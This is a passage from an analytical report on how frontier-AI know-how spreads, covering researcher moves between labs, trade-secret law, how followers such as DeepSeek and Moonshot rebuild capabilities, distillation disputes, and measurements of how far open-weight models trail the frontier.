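Judgement takes longest to acquire and probably keeps its value longest. It includes guessing which results from small experiments will hold up in large ones. Like the weapons designers' skill, it comes mainly from doing the work several times, and only a few organisations can afford to give people that practice with frontier models.

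Researchers who change labs can also bring in other people's knowledge through their contacts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that Mira Murati had recruited about 60 people, 20 of them from OpenAI, before she announced Thinking Machines. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. A group that moves together can rebuild parts of a pipeline that no single member fully knows.

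### Trading know-how without changing jobs

Contacts can spread know-how even if no one changes employers. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel companies that melt scrap in small, efficient mills. Ten of them reported routinely exchanging technical know-how with other companies, sometimes with direct competitors. Engineers phoned acquaintances at other companies for advice, and some companies trained competitors' workers for free. Von Hippel had added the eleventh company to his sample because it did not take part in these exchanges.

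He explained the practice with a simple model. Two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. R is what a company earns from a piece that both of them have, and ΔR is the extra it earns from a piece that it alone has. One company's total earnings are then:

| | The other company shares | The other company does not share |
|---|---|---|
| **This company shares** | 2R | R |
| **This company does not share** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

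If both companies share, each earns 2R. If neither does, each earns R + ΔR, where ΔR is what exclusive possession adds. Both therefore do better by sharing when R is larger than ΔR. Suppose R is 10. If ΔR is 3, each company earns 20 if both share and 13 if neither does. If ΔR is 15, each still earns 20 if both share but 25 if neither does. In either case, a company earns most by taking the other's know-how and giving nothing back, but sharing lasts because the engineers expect to need each other again.

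The model fits what the engineers told von Hippel. They shared solutions to problems that any competent company could have solved with some time and money, and withheld whatever they considered vital. Aerospace engineers usually shared freely but stopped when their employers were competing for an important government contract.

If AI researchers behave similarly, fixes for ordinary engineering problems will spread between labs fairly freely, but a new training method that could put one lab ahead for half a year will not spread this way. Von Hippel's evidence is indirect, though. He could not check what the companies told him about their trading, and he found almost no trading in some industries. AI labs also have more at stake in their methods than a steel mill has in a better furnace roof.

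### Non-compete agreements

Employers can try to keep know-how through non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats nearly all such agreements as void.

In 1999 the American legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley outgrew its main rival, the technology district along Route 128 near Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced these agreements, while engineers in California could move freely between companies and take their tacit knowledge with them. Each company would have preferred to keep its own people, but all of them gained because they could hire experienced staff and because know-how could leave a failing business. Gilson thought that trade-secret law was a poor substitute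 for non-competes, since an employer has to prove that somebody misused a particular secret. His argument rests largely on comparing two regions that also differed in business culture and industries, so it cannot establish how much of the difference in growth came from the law.

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where non-compete agreements can be enforceable. According to Nolan, it reportedly bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months and pays their normal salaries during that time. If methods keep improving at their long-run pace, a technique that was the best available when a researcher left will need about 1.7 times as much compute as the newest one after six months, and 2.8 times as much after twelve. A year's wait therefore probably removes much of the value of the methods a researcher remembers, but far less of the value of their judgement or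 contacts.

### Trade-secret suits

Companies in California can't use non-competes, but they can sue over trade secrets instead. Lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies increasingly bring such suits against competitors and former employees, partly because AI technology has little other legal protection.

In the main case between two frontier labs, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that former employees had taken confidential information to new jobs at OpenAI, including source code related to its chatbot Grok. A federal judge dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the revised version on June 15, this time without allowing xAI to try again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced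 an engineer to misappropriate secrets, or that he had disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that she dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

The ruling shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible, even when the complaint concerns files, which can leave a record when somebody copies them. Advice given from memory leaves no such record, so a lab that lost only its researchers' judgement would have an even weaker case. The ruling still doesn't allow anyone to take source code.

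In a second dispute, which is still open, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had recruited Apple employees and "extracted their knowledge" of confidential matters (complaint quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). OpenAI countersued on November 27. It accuses Apple of learning its secrets from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it.

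That dispute concerns consumer devices, so its outcome will have little bearing on methods for training models. The dispute may matter more as a deterrent. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that Apple is trying to intimidate employees who are considering jobs elsewhere. Even a suit that a company loses can make its remaining staff more cautious about leaving, or about what they say afterwards.

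### How many researchers move, and where they go

The best recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people at 10 companies, based on public information from August 2026. The analysis covers research scientists, engineers and similar staff, but not managers or executives, and it may miss people whose jobs are poorly documented in public sources.

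| Lab | Research and engineering hires per leaver | Yearly growth in these staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | about 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, so its position has weakened considerably. But the number of leavers matters more to the spread of know-how than the ratio does, and a lab with a high ratio can still lose many researchers. For example, a lab might start the year with 1,000 researchers, hire 1,140 and lose 200. It would have 5.7 hires per leaver and would have nearly doubled in size, much like OpenAI, but 200 people would also have taken its know-how elsewhere.

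Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Of those leaving, 19.2% specialised in language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, compared with 15.6% of new arrivals. DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost, so the number of such specialists probably did not fall. But people with the know-how that mattered most to its competitors left at a slightly higher rate than the rest.

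Other researchers left to found companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. David Silver, who led work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Two other former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

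Limits on publishing at DeepMind may have led more researchers to take their know-how to other labs. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the new rules, and his researchers think the rules made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to publish. Competitors' pay and shares and DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to products also drew people away, so the publication rules are at most part of the explanation.

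### The odds of keeping a secret

A simple calculation illustrates why the number of people who know a secret matters so much. Assume that each of them has an 8% chance of joining a rival in any one year, and that they decide independently. The chance that none of n people does so within t years is:

0.92^(n × t)

| People who know the secret | None joins a rival within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
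|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 81% | 66% | 29% |
| 30 | 29% | 8% | Less than 0.1% |

A lab with five people who have the unwritten skill has about a two-in-three chance of going a year without losing any of them to a rival, compared with about one in twelve for a lab with thirty.

The 8% is an assumption, but the available data make it plausible. Nolan reported in 2025 that, according to the investment firm SignalFire, Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, and OpenAI 67%. None of them had been there longer than two years, so Anthropic was losing at least 11% of them a year and OpenAI at least 18%. The share of DeepMind's leavers who joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI suggests that 60% of leavers go to rivals. If so, an employee's yearly chance of moving to a rival is roughly 6% to 11%. These figures cover all employees, and the holders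 of a lab's best secrets may behave differently because they get both the best offers from rivals and the largest payments to stay.

Departures are not independent either, because colleagues often leave together. In the extreme case where thirty people always move as one group, the chance that none leaves in a year is 92%, compared with 8% if each decides independently. The lab then loses its secret much less often, but when it does, the rival gets the whole team.

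The calculation also assumes that every holder knows the entire secret and that every departure leaks it. That is reasonable for a compact idea like the transformer but not for a training pipeline. If five people each knew a different part of a method, a rival's chance of hiring all five in one year would be 0.08^5, or about three in a million. In practice a rival would not need all five, since it could work out some parts itself. Still, people who change labs spread ideas much more reliably than they spread pipelines. Even a rival that gets the whole method needs the computing power to use it.

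### Does the know-how stay among insiders?

Much of this movement seems to be within one small group of companies. Of the people who left DeepMind, 60% went to just three companies. In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines' founding team, two of them official co-founders, returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that another researcher left for OpenAI the same week and that another co-founder had already gone to Meta. The established companies could offer more cash, shares that were easier to sell, and more chips, so even researchers who leave the group may be drawn back into it.

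Von Hippel's findings strengthen the objection. Companies shared valuable know-how only with those that could offer something of similar value in return, and he noted that a group of companies could profit by trading among themselves and excluding others. Collins found a similar preference among laser laboratories. In the same way, AI labs could learn each other's secrets every few months while people outside learned almost nothing.

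But the labs are growing too fast to fill their jobs by hiring from each other. All four in Zeki's comparison hire more people than they lose, and the lowest ratio is about two to one. Even if every researcher who left one of the four joined another, these moves could fill at most half of the open positions, and fewer at the fastest-growing labs, so the rest of the hires must come from elsewhere. Zeki's published figures do not distinguish new graduates from people who had already trained large models at other companies. Either way, people from outside these four labs now work beside experienced staff, which is how tacit skill spreads.

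Start-ups widen the group in a different way, by adding places where people can learn the know-how under somebody who doesn't answer to the old lab. Their founders are already insiders, so a new company does not by itself increase the number of people who have it. Thinking Machines is an encouraging case, because it released Inkling about six months after losing several of its most prominent researchers. Enough of the skill had evidently spread through the rest of the team. Its large funding also helped, and few start-ups could survive such losses without that kind of money.

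Chinese developers are stronger evidence that the know-how has spread beyond the original group. DeepSeek and Moonshot build competitive models, yet Kahn and Goldman note that they do not compete with the American labs for staff. Their skill must therefore come largely from other sources, such as publications, distillation and their own practice. Zeki found that local companies such as Sakana AI and Sarvam AI were gaining a larger share of technical staff in other Asian markets.

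Nuclear history suggests that this pattern is common. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found no mass exodus to foreign weapons programmes. Countries that built nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad and returned. A country that wants its own AI experts may likewise not need to hire from OpenAI, as long as its students and young researchers can learn the work somewhere. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear scientists could learn much of what they needed in civilian research centres, whereas the most advanced AI training takes place inside companies. Governments can also restrict who travels in either direction.

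So the group's membership is not fixed. Many new people join each year, and a second group has formed in China. But the labs decide whom to admit, and a profession can grow quickly and still control entry, as Weber's guilds did. Zeki's analysis covers only 20,900 people, and only some of them have helped to train a frontier model. Everyone else who wants to acquire the tacit skill still has to persuade one of a few dozen organisations to hire them.

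Free movement keeps any one lab from monopolising know-how, but it also gives researchers more bargaining power. A lab that cannot forbid its researchers to leave has to pay them to stay, which helps individual researchers become rich. According to Nolan, some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year by 2025. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to keep people from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist.

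## How followers rebuild a new capability

Chinese developers hire few people from the American labs, so they mostly have to reproduce new capabilities from outside. A fast follower usually goes through five steps:

1. A leading lab announces a model that can do something new.
2. Rivals infer the likely method from the announcement, the model's behaviour, published research and industry gossip.
3. They run experiments to find a version of the method that works.
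4. They may also train on the leading model's answers.
5. They train a full model and release it.

Just announcing a new capability helps rivals, much as knowing that a bomb could work helped the physicists at Livermore. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect to that of the first four-minute mile, since rivals put much more effort into their own attempts once they know the capability is possible.

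Experiments at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power than the final training runs, which suggests that followers can't simply copy a finished recipe. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It won an international prediction contest at the end of 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar system it had built in the roughly seven months since the contest.

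The team knew AlphaFold 2 only in outline. It knew that a single network predicted a protein's finished shape from the sequences of related proteins, that the network used attention, and that one part of it treated a shape the same way whatever its orientation. It did not know the exact design, the formulas that measured errors during training, or DeepMind's other training techniques. DeepMind had not released the program, so the team could not generate large numbers of AlphaFold 2's predictions to train on.

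RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used about half as much training compute, so missing know-how may not explain the entire difference. Still, the RoseTTAFold team had rebuilt most of the capability from a rough description and its own experiments.

This is the most encouraging case for the spread of know-how, because the followers were academics. But they needed only 64 chips for four weeks. DeepSeek-R1 took more than a thousand times as much compute as AlphaFold 2, so few university teams could rebuild a frontier language model.

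### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company said it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not publish the algorithm. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025.

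The basic idea of a reasoning model was hard to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared. It had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, and by December 2024 it had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's announcement probably helped most by indicating that combining the two was worth a large training run.

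DeepSeek still had to find out what would go wrong. It trained its first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. It reached 77.9% accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, and 86.7% when it attempted each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer. But its answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and it did poorly at tasks such as writing.

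For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore started with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It selected good answers from the resulting model, combined them with examples of other tasks for another stage of training, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published nothing about o1 that explained how to solve these problems.

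Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including its base model. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check most of this figure. It counts six operations for each parameter that is active, for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much, but this is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the numbers needed for a similar check.

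OpenAI's lead was also longer than the four months between the two releases. If it had kept o1 secret for about ten months, as Shlegeris reported, DeepSeek was more than a year behind the original discovery. Other leading labs may have been faster. Epoch AI has heard, but not confirmed, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

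The $5.6 million that many people took as the price of catching up with OpenAI comes from the report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, rather than from the work on R1. Liu and colleagues multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The initial training on text cost $5.328 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts cost $238,000, and all further training cost only $10,000.

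Liu and colleagues stated that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The total is a rental price for one run, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. Even the $10,000 is incomplete, because DeepSeek used an internal R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, and the figure does not cover that model's training.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysis by SemiAnalysis that puts its hardware spending at well over $500 million and its total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, roughly 90 and 290 times the $5.6 million cost of the V3 run. DeepSeek could use the same machines for many experiments and models, and to serve its customers, so neither sum is the cost of V3 alone. But a newcomer with only $5.6 million could not have done what DeepSeek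 did, because it would first have had to work out how to train the model.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, and q(v) is the student's, training reduces this quantity:

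−Σ p(v) × log q(v), summed over all tokens v

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and "Melbourne" 0.02. A student model trained on these probabilities learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are more plausible. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word "Canberra", so a rival can only train its own model to give that word a higher probability.

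Rivals make up for this by collecting long answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now usually use "distillation" to mean training on such text. If the text includes the steps that led to the answer, the model trained on it can learn to imitate those too, so developers particularly want another model's hidden reasoning.

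DeepSeek demonstrated the technique with its own models. It used about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
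| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME. It is also much smaller relative to R1 than it appears in the table, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token.

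The smallest student kept 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its result on GPQA is weaker still, since guessing among the four options would score 25%. A very small model seems able to retain standard school-level methods, while difficult problems and specialised knowledge need a larger one.

The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, less than 1/3,000 of the text that DeepSeek used for V3's initial training. This was enough because Alibaba had already trained the student models on a vast amount of text. They had learned a lot of mathematics, and distillation added a way of working through problems.

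Scores on a few tests can exaggerate the benefit of distillation, because a developer can choose training examples that suit those tests. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar performance across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably not close it.

### How much do Chinese labs rely on distillation?

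In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a minimum for each company. Lambert assumed that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which implies the amounts in the last column:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
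|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

Lambert considers DeepSeek's total negligible for a large model, but thinks the other two companies collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. "Negligible" may be slightly too strong, given how much 4 billion tokens improved the Qwen models. But DeepSeek divided its exchanges among several purposes, including finding answers that would satisfy Chinese censors on politically sensitive questions.

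According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, to use the grades in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a stronger accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation.

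The agencies' published evidence about DeepSeek, the most famous case, is weak. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for the updated versions of R1 and V3 that it released later in 2025. The list omits o1, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting that model's hidden reasoning. The agencies may have unpublished evidence. Their published evidence indicates that distillation was widespread, but does not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

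Reuters' investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (November 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model. OpenAI had released the preview of o1 only two months earlier. Researchers at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

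In the documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but does not tell companies to use American models. Many of the examples are small models for particular tasks, so the investigation is better evidence that the practice is common than that China's best models depend on it.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. According to an American official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. The same official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes.

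The Chinese defence is correct about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and American labs make their smaller models this way. The complaint is about permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without its consent. Thinking Machines, by contrast, used answers from a Kimi model that Moonshot had released for download.

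Several researchers who train models think both governments overstate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that a leading model's answers mainly give a student model a good start. The largest gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Methods like GRPO adjust the probability of answers the model has just generated, so another model's answers are a poor substitute. Beren thinks the main difficulties are creating varied tasks, scoring answers reliably and keeping the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, and a follower has to solve these itself.

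In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A smaller one sometimes works better, for reasons developers do not fully understand. He and Beren have both used text from other models in their own work, so they have direct experience of what distillation can do, but also a stake in it remaining acceptable.

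The disagreement is about what would happen if American labs managed to cut off access. Beren expects Chinese labs to continue without much trouble, since R1-Zero learned to reason without copied examples and China has plenty of experts who could write new ones. R1-Zero is good evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because its base model was trained on a lot of internet text that may have included other models' answers.

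The effect would probably differ between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs such as Moonshot distil because they lack good data, while the AI divisions of large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. Those divisions would still have that data if they couldn't distil, though they distil too if the agencies' later accusation against Alibaba is right.

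### Kimi K3, a follower in 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate copying from independent work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's combined index of nine tests, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60.

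NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that this data affected K3. Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the American government had withdrawn Fable about a month before K3's launch. Moonshot must have done most of the work on so large a model before Fable 5 existed. But developers use distilled answers late in training, so Moonshot could have added some in the last few weeks before launch.

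K3 was much weaker at hacking than at most other things. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5.

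The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap in hacking ability. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking at that level. The government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers could not copy. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking tasks.

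Moonshot's own contributions are easier to establish, because it published them. In an ordinary deep network, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes to the next. Moonshot's "attention residuals" let a layer vary how much it draws from different groups of earlier layers. In its experiments, a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match the performance of a standard one. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model also did most of the optimization of the low-level programs that run on the chips, according to Kimi's launch post, so Moonshot no longer relied only on its own staff and other companies' models to make progress.

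### What a successful follower has learned

A developer who trains on a leader's answers learns what good answers look like, but not how the leader created the tasks, chose the data or recovered from failed runs. The developer also needs new answers whenever the leader releases a new model. MiniMax showed this dependence when it quickly switched to Anthropic's newest model. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues add in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that such reliance can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or unfamiliar tasks.

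DeepSeek clearly learned more than this, since it solved problems without answers to copy. One involved V3's specialised sub-networks, called experts. Like Inkling, V3 uses only a few of them for each token. If it keeps using the same few, the others learn little and some chips sit idle. The usual solution is to penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

Liu and colleagues describe a different solution. The model gives each expert i a score s_i for how well it suits the current token, and DeepSeek adds an adjustable number b_i. The model then picks the experts with the highest values of:

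s_i + b_i

After each training step, the software lowers b_i slightly for experts that had too much work and raises it for those that had too little. This changes only which experts the model picks. The original score still determines how much each expert's result counts, so the correction interferes less with what the model is learning.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory a model needs to generate text. A model normally stores a large amount of data about every earlier token, and DeepSeek found a way to compress this data into far fewer numbers. It also did much of V3's training in a less precise number format, which saves time and memory. DeepSeek says nobody had validated training in such a format at that scale before.

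Such methods also spread in the other direction, as Inkling's design illustrates. Leading labs can read the same papers and have more computing power to apply them. Epoch AI points out that the largest advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Followers have so far been better at making a known approach cheaper than at finding the next one, though they have also had far fewer chips to test ideas.

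How a follower catches up affects how many new experts there are. When DeepSeek rebuilt reasoning through its own experiments, more people learned how to create such a model, and they could continue without OpenAI. When a company mostly copies another model's answers, its customers gain a capable model, but the number of people who could build the next one hardly grows. Most cases combine both, and even the successful ones have so far added experts only at a handful of well-funded companies.

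## How far behind the followers stay

Followers can rebuild a new capability, but the leaders keep working in the meantime. Researchers measure the remaining distance in two ways. The capability lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after a leader does. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same day.

### Months and points

Both measures need a single scale for models from different years. Researchers usually use an index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Let S be the best follower's score on a given day, L the best leader's score on that day, and T the date when a leader first scored at least S. Then:

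lag = the given day − T

gap = L − S

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this calculation for 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 31 points behind with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days and 45 points behind.

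The lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A figure from the day of a release therefore understates how far behind the follower usually is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap that "resets every release cycle", so an average over several months is more informative than a figure from a single date.

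### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI has published two such averages, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it drew one line through the scores of the best models overall and another through those of the best open-weight models, starting in January 2023. The open-weight line trailed by an average of 3.5 months, rounded to three in the headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In score, it trailed by an average of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap sometimes closed completely, as in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

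In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method and found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months and by an average of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured the lag from the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations.

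The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that followers are losing ground, because the method changed and four months is well within the earlier interval. The definition of catching up affects the estimate more. When Epoch AI required an open-weight model to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag became six months.

Other tests mostly show longer lags. A separate 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

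Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months old in simulated attacks on a company network. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. The narrowing AISI found may not have lasted, although AISI and Epoch used different tests.

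These figures concern models that often need a data centre. Capabilities take a little longer to reach personal computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The same model can be two months behind the frontier on one scale and eight months behind on another. The table's general index comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's scores. The government assessment is by CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI. The DeepSeek result comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the GLM result from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

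| Lag in months | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI's overall assessment | About 8 | About 6 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | More than 7 | Almost 7 |

One likely cause is that followers tune their models for public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on that test than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

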